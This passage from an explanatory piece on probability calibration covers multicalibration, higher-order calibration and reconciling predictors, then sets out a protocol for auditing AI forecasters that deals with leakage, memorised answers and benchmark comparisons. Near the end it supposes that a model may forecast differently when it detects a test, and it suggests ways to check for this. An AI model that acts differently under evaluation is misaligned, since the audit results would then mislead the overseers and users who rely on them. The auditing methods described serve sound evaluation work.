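| Pairs, better network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, other network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Spread of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

On the harder version, the eight networks' error nearly tripled, but the spread of their predictions stayed the same because they all made the same mistakes.

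The method also works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with any true statement about the digit. An answer can have a low probability because the model is unsure of the digit or because there are many ways to state it. Suppose the model gives all ten digits equal probability and gives "That is the number 7" a probability of 2%. When its input also includes that answer from someone else, the probability rises to 20%. The first probability divided by the second, 0.1, is the model's chance of being right about the 7. If the model had been certain of the 7 from the start, the probability would have been 20% both times.

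When Johnson and colleagues discarded answers with a low ratio, about as many false statements remained as with the other filters they tried, or fewer. The method depends on calibration over pairs of whole sentences, which is hard to achieve. Some ratios were above 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and a few were above 10,000.

### Higher-order calibration

The average squared error doesn't show how the errors are distributed across cases. Suppose a predictor says 50% for a large group of cases. The true probability might be 30% for half of them and 70% for the rest, so that every forecast is off by 20 percentage points. Or it might be exactly 50% for 84% of them, 0% for 8% and 100% for 8%, so that most forecasts are exactly right and the rest are off by 50 points. The average squared error is 0.04 in both situations.

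A *higher-order predictor* gives a distribution of possible true probabilities instead of a single number. It is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the cases that receive the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities are distributed that way. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and showed how to test for it with $k$ independent outcomes per case. For kind A, such a predictor would predict a true probability of 0.8 for every case in the coin world, and 1 for 80% of cases and 0 for the other 20% in the cipher world.

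Bayesian models and groups of networks already produce distributions like this, but that isn't evidence that the distributions are right. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proposes a check called epistemic calibration, which requires the event rate among cases with the same predicted distribution to match that distribution's mean. The check needs only one outcome per case, so it can't show whether the distribution's spread is right. A predictor that gave the cipher-world answer in the coin world would pass, because the mean is 0.8 in both.

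The method of Ahdritz and colleagues can start from any ordinary predictor:

1. Group the cases that receive the same forecast, or nearly the same.
2. Collect $k$ outcomes for each of a sample of cases in the group.
3. Record the share of 1s for each case.
4. Use the resulting collection of shares as the predicted distribution for every case in the group, including new ones.

Two outcomes per case give only a crude picture of the true probabilities, because the recorded share can only be 0, 1/2 or 1. But $k$ outcomes per case determine the first $k$ moments of the distribution of true probabilities, and the first two moments are enough to split the squared loss into error and chance. The two 50% groups above have the same first three moments, so telling them apart takes four outcomes per case. Even then, all four outcomes agree in 24.8% of cases in the first group and 26.5% in the second,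 so an auditor would need thousands of cases to see the difference. As $k$ grows, the recorded shares approach the true probabilities. For yes-or-no outcomes, the average error is at most $1/(2\sqrt{k})$, a limit of 0.1 for 25 outcomes per case and 0.05 for 100.

The number of cases required depends heavily on the goal. Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how much of a group's squared loss comes from chance, to within 0.025 with 95% confidence. The paper's general bound requires about 74,000 pairs. For this purpose alone, the auditor can count the pairs that disagree, which requires about 740 pairs by Hoeffding's inequality. The number required also grows quickly with the number of categories. With ten categories, two labels can form 55 combinations and ten labels can form 92,378. Ahdritz and colleagues leave open whether it is better to use a fixed labelling budget for more labels per case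 or for more cases.

Their main experiment also used CIFAR-10H. They trained an ordinary network on other images, sorted its forecasts into 100 groups, and applied the four steps to half of the 10,000 photographs. On the other half, the estimates of how much people truly disagreed became more accurate as $k$ rose, and using more than two labels clearly helped. This fits the theory because they measured disagreement by Shannon entropy, which two moments don't determine.

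The images where the model attributed its uncertainty mostly to its own limitations were easy for people but unusual, such as objects photographed from odd angles or very close up. A developer could hope to improve the model's predictions on those. The images where it attributed its uncertainty mostly to chance were generally blurred or ambiguous. A few looked clear but had divided the annotators, including one of a cat in someone's arms.

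### When two predictors disagree

For events that happen only once, a second predictor can provide some of the missing evidence. If one predictor assigns a probability of 70% and another assigns 30% to the same cases, the outcomes will show that at least one is wrong. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023) give a procedure that uses such disagreements to improve both predictors.

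Suppose two predictors differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases. Divide those cases into the ones where the first predictor is higher and the ones where the second is higher. The larger group contains at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases. Within it, the two average forecasts are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, so the event rate must be at least $\varepsilon/2$ away from one of them. Shifting that predictor's forecasts for the group by the size of the gap makes them right on average, and it lowers the squared loss by the group's share times the gap squared. That is at least

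$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\cdot\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big)^2 = \frac{\alpha\varepsilon^2}{8}.$$

The procedure then looks for disagreements again. Since the loss can't fall forever, the procedure must eventually stop, and the two predictors then differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on less than a share $\alpha$ of cases. Each shift is a repair of the kind described earlier, with the disagreement used as the distinguisher, so no search is needed.

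In this invented example, one predictor uses only a scan and the other only a blood test. There are 250 patients in each row.

| Patients | Share surviving | Scan predictor | Blood predictor | Both, after reconciliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good scan, good blood test | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Good scan, bad blood test | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Bad scan, good blood test | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
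| Bad scan, bad blood test | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both predictors start out calibrated with a squared loss of 0.21, so neither check gives a reason to prefer one. Their predictions differ by 0.4 for each of the 500 patients in the middle rows, and each prediction is off by 0.2. Correcting one predictor in one row lowers its loss by $0.25 \times 0.2^2 = 0.01$. After four corrections, the predictions match for every patient and each predictor has a loss of 0.19.

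The two predictors are still wrong about half of the patients. Both give patients with two good results a 70% chance of survival, but 90% of them survive. The procedure never examined this group because the predictors agreed about it. A calibration table would now reveal the error, and fixing it would reduce the loss to 0.17. *Cross-calibration*, which checks the event rate for every combination of the two forecasts, would have found the error from the start. No check of this kind can show that the final forecasts equal the true probabilities, since a cipher might still determine who survives. Roth and colleagues also say that agreement is guaranteed but truth is not.

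Agreement is especially weak evidence when the predictors learned from the same data by similar methods, like the eight networks in the photograph experiment. Disagreement is more informative, and it gives a lower bound on the error before any outcome is known. If the average squared difference between two predictors is $D$, at least one has an inaccuracy of $D/4$ or more. In the example $D$ is 0.08, so at least one predictor had an inaccuracy of at least 0.02.

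The two intensive care models that Stern discusses gave forecasts more than 20 percentage points apart for about a fifth of patients. For at least half of those patients, the same model must have given the higher forecast. In that group, at least one model's average forecast must have been off from the actual death rate by at least 10 points. A doctor who had both models' risk factors could therefore have improved on at least one of the models, so the disagreement is more useful than Stern suggests.

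Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models for five public datasets, including ones on income, credit and reoffending. They looked for disagreements of more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. The theoretical limit ranged from 344 to 5,256 rounds, but every run finished within seven. In nearly all runs, no disagreements of that size remained on new cases, and the models' losses generally fell.

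When Behzad and colleagues reconciled more than two models one after another, the order affected the result. On the income dataset, one order gave a final loss of 0.155 and another gave 0.146. On their one regression task, averaging the models' predictions gave a lower error than their procedure. Their procedure was more robust than a majority vote when they replaced some of the models with random ones.

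The amount of data required doesn't depend on how complicated the predictors are, but the outcomes must be fresh. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the amount grows as $1/(\alpha^3\varepsilon^2)$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, that is about 400 times the data needed to measure the event rate in a group that makes up 5% of the population. The predictors will always disagree about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more effort on these cases, for example by sending them to a panel of experts, or using whichever forecast is more favourable to the person.

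### Knowledge that isn't in the record

A predictor can make perfect use of a patient's description and still lack information that the person who met the patient has. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) designed a test for this in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and applied it to 3,617 emergency patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding.

Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for nine features, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. It leaves out other relevant features, such as whether the patient takes blood thinners. Alur and colleagues treated each physician's decision to admit a patient as a forecast of an adverse outcome, which they defined as needing an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, dying within 30 days, or going home and having to come back within 30 days.

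The physicians' decisions were less accurate overall than the score. They admitted 86% of patients, and their decisions matched the outcomes 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, and would have admitted 98% of the patients with adverse outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%. But a less accurate forecaster can still have information that the score leaves out.

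To check whether the physicians knew anything relevant beyond the nine features, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine. If the physicians knew nothing more, swapping the two decisions in a pair would be as likely to improve the match with the outcomes as to worsen it. The researchers made 1,000 artificial records by flipping a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap, and counted how often an artificial record matched the outcomes as well as the real one did.

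A swap changes nothing in most pairs, because both patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. It made a difference in 44 of 1,000 identical pairs. In 42 of those, the physicians had admitted the patient who later had the adverse outcome and sent the other home. Chance would have produced about 22. The p-value was below 0.001, so no formula that uses only those nine features could reproduce the information in the physicians' decisions.

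Another possible explanation is that being in hospital might itself make an urgent procedure more likely. The decisions would then match the outcomes even if the physicians had no special insight. Alur and colleagues reply that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure, and that the readmission criterion catches patients who were wrongly sent home. This makes the explanation less likely, but they acknowledge that their test doesn't allow for decisions that affect outcomes. The size of the benefit is also uncertain, because the result depends on 44 pairs and doesn't show how much a forecast would improve if it included the physician's opinion.

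To use this extra knowledge, a hospital could add the physician's decision as a tenth feature, or find out what the physicians had noticed and record that.

Exact matches between patients become rare as their descriptions get longer. When Alur and colleagues paired as many patients as they could, 265 of the 1,808 pairs did not match exactly, and with whole medical histories there might be no exact matches. One alternative is to pair patients who received the same forecast from a particular predictor. This tests whether the physician adds anything to that predictor, though the physician's extra knowledge might come from something in the file that the predictor failed to use.

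Two patients with the same nine features also provide repeated outcomes for the same description, so a hospital could use those 1,000 pairs to measure the inaccuracy of any forecast based on the nine features, at least for patients with features common enough to have a match.

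## Testing AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a language model combined with software that searches for news, prompts the model for a probability and often averages several answers. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments for these systems, with questions like whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15, 2026. Here a case is one question, with its background text and the forecast date. The predictor is the whole system, not just the language model.

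### An audit protocol

An auditor can run the test in five steps:

1. Freeze the model version, the prompt, the search tools, the rule for combining answers and any recalibration.
2. Choose a batch of questions with fixed closing dates, and collect every forecast before any of the questions resolves.
3. Log each forecast, with the time and all the text that the system read and wrote.
4. Write down the distinguishers and the tolerance before learning any outcome.
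5. After the last closing date, compute each advantage over the whole batch.

Useful distinguishers could depend on the question's topic, its source, the time until it closes, the forecast probability, and a rival forecast, such as a prediction market price.

A model's name isn't enough to identify the predictor. According to its maker, GreeneiBot2, which won Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several news searches in parallel and combines forecasts from multiple runs. Changing any of these parts creates a different predictor. A provider can also replace the model without changing its name. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, collected forecasts about cancer trials twice in October 2026, using the same identifier for a Google model both times. A newer model answered the second time and did noticeably better.

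Some systems also give different answers to the same question. Fezzi asked four models about each of 150 trials six times. For about a fifth of the trials, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100%. The log therefore has to contain the forecast the system originally issued, not one the auditor obtained by asking again.

Collecting all forecasts before any outcomes are known prevents a system from adjusting later forecasts to offset its past errors, as a defensive forecaster would. In a tournament where questions open one after another, a system could make these adjustments just by reading about the earlier outcomes.

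### What 300 questions can reveal

Suppose an auditor follows the protocol with 300 yes-or-no questions and 20 distinguishers. The table shows invented results for six of the distinguishers. Each outputs 1 if the question belongs to its group and the event happened. "Events forecast" is the sum of the forecasts in the group.

| Group | Questions | Events forecast | Events that happened | Advantage | Gap in standard deviations |
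|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 300 | 120 | 105 | −0.050 | −2.2 |
| Geopolitics | 80 | 34 | 20 | −0.047 | −3.9 |
| Closes after more than 60 days | 100 | 42 | 34 | −0.027 | −2.0 |
| Written automatically from a database | 150 | 58 | 55 | −0.010 | −0.6 |
| Forecast of 80% or more | 40 | 36 | 32 | −0.013 | −2.1 |
| Market price at least 10 points lower | 60 | 33 | 20 | −0.043 | −3.8 |

If the forecasts are right and the outcomes are independent, the variance of the number of events is the sum of $p(1-p)$. With 20 distinguishers, a threshold of three standard deviations gives about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

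Two groups of questions cross the threshold. The system's forecasts are about 18 percentage points too high on geopolitics questions, and about 22 points too high on questions where the market's forecast was well below the system's. The distinguisher for all questions has a larger advantage than the distinguisher for either group, but chance could more easily explain it. Its true advantage could be anywhere from about −0.12 to 0.02, so the auditor can't tell whether the system meets a tolerance of 0.05.

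The auditor also can't conclude that the system is overconfident when it gives 80% or more. Those forecasts averaged 90% and the events happened 80% of the time, but 40 questions are too few to rule out bad luck.

With 20 distinguishers and an average $p(1-p)$ of 0.16, the auditor would have an 80% chance of detecting an average error of 9 percentage points across all 300 questions. For the same chance of detection, the average error would have to be about 15 points in a group of 100 questions and about 22 points in a group of 50.

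Nearly settled questions are even less informative. They make up much of ForecastBench, a public benchmark that compares AI systems with skilled human forecasters. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) found that half of the market questions were priced within 5 points of 0% or 100%. Suppose a system gives 2% to 150 questions whose true rate is 4%. Its forecasts imply three events, but six will happen on average. Even an auditor who ran only this test, at the 5% level, would detect the error only about 40% of the time.

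A few hundred questions are therefore enough to detect large, widespread errors, such as consistently overestimating how quickly things change, but too few to check forecasts for small groups or rare events.

If the developers respond by lowering the geopolitics forecasts, they need new questions to tell whether the change helped. In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose a betting rule for deciding whether to adopt such a change. They tested it on language models' confidence in their own answers. A gambler bets that the new version has a lower squared loss than the old one, and the developer adopts the new version only if the gambler wins enough. The developer can limit the chance of adopting a change that doesn't help. In 47,400 replays on existing data, the rule led to the adoption of a version with lower loss on held-out data 43% of the time, compared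 with 15% for a rule based on a standard confidence bound.

### How AI forecasters stood in late 2026

Metaculus compares a team of its best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, whose forecasts it hides from the bots. The score below is positive if the bots did better. On yes-or-no questions, one point is roughly a 1% difference in the probability given to what happened.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
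|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). That doesn't establish an exact tie. In spring, with 99 shared questions, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37. The result is for a team of the top ten bots, whereas a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

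ForecastBench uses market questions, which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events, and dataset questions, which come from templates applied to sources such as economic statistics. It compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary table that covers only dataset questions, seventeen submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

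The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, so the comparison with current systems is indirect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

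Comparing published scores from different dates can also be misleading. ForecastBench converts its results to an index on which 100% is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess, according to the research group Epoch AI. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although neither their forecasts nor their difficulty-adjusted score had changed. The index fell because the conversion depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions, which had become harder.

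Forecasters on the main table can see each market question's price from ten days before forecasts are due. In ForecastBench's own baseline runs, models scored 51.5 without this price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price alone as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

Dominus compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 entries did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because the price on the due date is more accurate than the older price in the prompt. But about three quarters of the entries in the published table also scored no better than the older price.

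A rival's forecast $q$ gives a distinguisher directly. For any case,

$$(y-p)^2 - (y-q)^2 = 2(q-p)(y-p) - (q-p)^2.$$

If a system's average squared loss is higher than the rival's by $\Delta$, a distinguisher with weight $q-p$ must have an advantage of at least $\Delta/2$. So at a small enough tolerance, every entry with a higher expected loss than the price fails against a distinguisher that has access to the price. An entry can also fail even though it beats the price on average, if the price reflects something that the entry's forecasts don't. Moving those forecasts partway towards the price would then improve them.

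Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to showing a real advantage over the price. Each did significantly better than the price in a test that did not correct for the number of entries being compared. Dominus argues that omitting the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander concludes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The results above support "equal" better than "beat". They also come from the best specialised systems, and mostly from questions that resolve within months. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasts, makes the last point about Metaculus's tournaments in *Not So Fast*, its reply to the parity claim.

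### Calibration as well as scores

A tie in average score doesn't show whether a system's 70% forecasts come true 70% of the time. Studies that measured this in 2025 found serious problems. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) introduced a set of prediction-market questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' training. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 test on 300 questions from the exchange Kalshi, in which frontier models were systematically overconfident and most did worse than always forecasting the base rate.

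Calibration also varied by topic. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025), GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 were well calibrated on politics and geopolitics, while DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had larger calibration errors on topics such as entertainment and technology.

Fezzi's study provides figures for newer models. It covers 675 late-stage cancer trials, of which 75.4% ran to completion and the rest stopped early. From the average forecasts, we can calculate the advantage of the distinguisher "the trial was completed":

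| Model | Average forecast | Advantage | Expected calibration error (10 bins) | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | 0.060 | 0.083 | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | 0.081 | 0.219 | 0.223 |

All four models were too pessimistic. Claude's advantage equals its calibration error, so its forecasts must have been too low or about right in nearly every bin. Claude still had the lowest loss because it was best at separating the trials that finished from those that stopped.

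DeepSeek did worse than a constant forecast of 75.4%, which would have had a loss of 0.185. It gave exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials, so its self-estimated loss was below 0.04, less than a fifth of the actual loss. A simple recalibration reduced the loss to 0.148.

These figures probably flatter the models, because they had seen many of the trials before.

### Where outcomes are plentiful

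Weather forecasters get far more feedback. An AI model that forecasts rain every day at 500 weather stations has 182,500 outcomes after a year. If those outcomes were independent, the auditor with 20 distinguishers could reliably catch an average error of 4 percentage points in a group that makes up 1% of the forecasts. Outcomes at stations under the same storm aren't independent, so the real gain is smaller. But a group like "coastal stations in winter" still has outcomes on dozens of days each year.

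Outcomes are also plentiful when the event is "this answer is correct" and researchers already know the right answers. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) studied multicalibration in this setting. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, answered questions from four standard benchmarks, and each answer received an initial score for its chance of being correct. The researchers then repaired the scores group by group, using a method much like the repair algorithm described earlier.

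Some groups were defined by topic, such as nutrition or computer security. The others were defined by features of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Another language model identified these features by answering fixed questions about each chain of thought, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

Repairing the scores by topic left errors that the chain of thought could reveal. The 87 computer-security answers with a repaired score between 70% and 80% had an average score of 76.1%, close to the 74.7% that were correct. But in 34 of the 87 cases, the model had considered several plausible answers, and it was right in only half of them. It was right in 90.6% of the other 53 cases. The average score was about 76% in both groups.

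The table shows the squared loss on answers that weren't used for the repairs:

| Groups used for the repairs | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers as one group | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Chain of thought | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

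Ordinary calibration accounted for most of the improvement. Adding the chain-of-thought groups to the topics lowered the loss by a further 4.5% to 15%. Using the chain-of-thought groups alone, without the topics, also made the scores better calibrated within topics than ordinary calibration did. Many of the errors seem to have depended on how the model reasoned, whatever the subject.

This works even if the chain of thought doesn't describe the model's real reasoning, as long as it is related to the errors. An auditor of event forecasts could define distinguishers from the logged text in the same way, for example by selecting forecasts whose reasoning never mentions a base rate. With a few hundred questions, though, such a distinguisher could detect only large errors.

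### Answers that leak into the test

A system that has already seen the outcome can pass an audit without being able to forecast. Fezzi found two ways this can happen in records of clinical trials.

One problem was that the trial descriptions leaked information about the outcome. For finished trials, the public registry lists the actual number of patients enrolled, not the planned number, and trials that stopped early usually have fewer patients. This figure is easy to mistake for part of a trial's design. Fezzi measured the leak as the chance that a completed trial ranks above a stopped one, where 0.5 means no information. Ranking trials by actual enrolment divided by planned enrolment gave 0.755. Planned enrolment alone gave 0.455, which is no better than chance.

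The other problem was that the models had memorized many of the trials. Fezzi removed the titles, registry numbers and enrolment figures, then asked the models to identify each trial from its design. They gave the exact eight-digit registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials.

Researchers often test on recent cases to rule out memory, but they can easily choose the wrong date for deciding which cases are recent. The trials that looked like a fair test, those with results posted on the registry in 2025 or later, had all reached their main endpoints before Claude's training cutoff, and the models recognized them about as often as the older ones.

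Performance fell on 136 other trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's cutoff in December 2025:

| Model | Original trials | Later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.716 | 0.574 |

(The numbers are again the chance of ranking a completed trial above a stopped one, here without the enrolment figures.) The fall could be due to having no remembered outcomes to draw on, but the later trials may also have been harder. Claude's lead over GPT-5.5 doesn't seem to come from remembered outcomes, because it was 0.01 on trials that resolved between the two models' cutoffs and 0.24 on trials that resolved after both. The 0.24 is uncertain because it depends on only nine stopped trials.

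Search tools can leak outcomes too. In "Future Is Unevenly Distributed", researchers limited a news search to articles from before each question was created, but the search still returned some later articles. A published training cutoff isn't a reliable safeguard either. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), the paper that introduced ForecastBench, notes that cutoffs are usually estimates and that later stages of training may add newer information. ForecastBench therefore uses only questions that nobody can answer yet, and the audit protocol does the same.

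### Questions that resolve together or early

The standard deviations in the 300-question example assume independent outcomes. Suppose the 80 geopolitics questions concern eight conflicts, with ten questions about each, and the outcomes within a conflict have a correlation of 0.2. The variance is then 2.8 times as large, so the gap of 14 events is 2.3 standard deviations instead of 3.9. The auditor no longer has enough evidence to fail the system on geopolitics.

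Dey and colleagues face the same problem when a language model gives several answers to one prompt, so their audit treats only the prompts as independent. An auditor of event forecasts can add up the errors within each conflict and compare the totals across conflicts, but eight totals contain little information. Questions can also be linked because they were forecast on the same date. The 39 superforecasters on ForecastBench all made their forecasts on one day, so a single surprising month could have affected many of their 57 resolved market questions.

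Auditors can also create a problem by scoring forecasts too early. Suppose a system correctly gives each of 200 events a 30% chance of happening within a year. About 60 will happen, and if they are spread evenly over the year, about 30 will have happened after six months. Those are the only questions resolved by then, because the other events could still happen. An auditor who scores only the resolved questions would find that events with a 30% forecast happen 100% of the time.

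The protocol avoids this by waiting for the last closing date. An auditor who needs earlier results should choose questions by closing date, regardless of when they resolve. Waiting for questions to close makes long-term forecasts slow to test, and good results on short-term questions don't establish that the system can predict events ten years away.

### From the test to ordinary use

Users may ask different questions from those in the audit. In the example, the forecasts were 5 points too high on average, because the large error on geopolitics affected only 80 of the 300 questions. If 80% of users' questions are about geopolitics and the errors within each topic stay the same, the average error rises to 14 points. An auditor can do this calculation for any mix of the groups in the audit, but not for kinds of questions the audit left out.

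New kinds of question can be much harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested models on predicting the results of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right about 20% of the time, regardless of how confident they were or how predictable they judged the result to be. Human experts were about equally accurate overall, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced.

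Alexander reports that progress in AI is another weak area. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the famous open math problems called the Millennium Problems that year. One surprise at 5% would be weak evidence, but Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

Forecasts can also change the outcomes. Suppose a funder cancels every clinical trial that a system gives less than a 50% chance of completion. If the system gives some trials 0%, it will always be right about them, even if most would have been completed with funding. Forecasts can also look wrong because people acted on them. If an electricity company prevents a blackout after seeing an 80% forecast of one, the forecast counts as an error even though it was useful. To avoid these problems, the audited forecasts can be hidden until the questions resolve,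 or ignored in a random sample of cases. Either way, the audit measures how good the forecasts are when nobody acts on them.

A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested. In its standard prompt, Metaculus tells the model that it is a professional forecaster interviewing for a job, then asks it to consider how each outcome could happen. Someone who asks a chatbot about an election is unlikely to write anything similar. The model could forecast more carefully in the tournament without intent to deceive, and a pass would apply only to forecasts made under those conditions.

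An auditor can check for this by asking the same questions in the test's wording and in ordinary users' wording. If the forecasts differ by 20 points on each question, at least one set has an average error of 10 points or more. But a model might detect a test from something other than its wording. It is safer to sample forecasts that the system has already given to real users, with their permission, and wait for the outcomes.

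### Consistency checks

When no outcomes are available, an auditor can still check whether a system's forecasts for related questions are consistent, as in the earlier example of the missing gene test. Suppose exactly one of two candidates will win an election, and a system gives each a 60% chance. The nearest consistent pair is 50% and 50%, so the average squared error relative to the true probabilities is at least 0.01. Whoever wins, the system's two squared losses will add up to 0.52, compared with 0.50 for forecasts of 50% each.

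Paleka and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Their software generates related questions, collects a system's forecasts and calculates how much an opponent could gain from inconsistencies between them, whatever the outcomes.

One test checks whether a system's conditional forecasts are consistent with its other forecasts. For example, a system might give a bill a 50% chance of passing and a 60% chance of being struck down by a court if it passes. The chance of both should then be 30%, but the system says 40%. An opponent who instead forecasts 53.5%, 65.2% and 34.8%, respectively, is consistent. The opponent's total log loss is 0.011 lower whether the court strikes down the law, the court upholds it, or the bill never passes. If the bill never passes, the conditional forecast isn't scored.

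Paleka and colleagues found that systems with more consistent forecasts also tended to have lower Brier scores on questions that later resolved. A consistency check can therefore give an early indication of which system is better, even for questions that won't resolve for years.

Such checks suit conditional questions, most of which never resolve because their condition doesn't occur. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The institute is now using a strategy game, *Freeciv*, to study forecasts of what would happen after a particular change. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see a range of outcomes, which they can't do with real events.

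Consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. A system that treats every event as the toss of a fair coin will assign 50% to one event, 50% to an unrelated one and 25% to both happening. These forecasts are perfectly consistent but contain no information about the world. A detailed simulation based on false assumptions can also give consistent answers to any number of questions.

A developer who fixes the inconsistencies may improve the forecasts' accuracy very little. In the election example, suppose one candidate's true chance of winning is 95%. The original forecasts of 60% and 60% have an average squared error of 0.2125. Changing them to 50% and 50% removes the inconsistency but lowers the error only to 0.2025.
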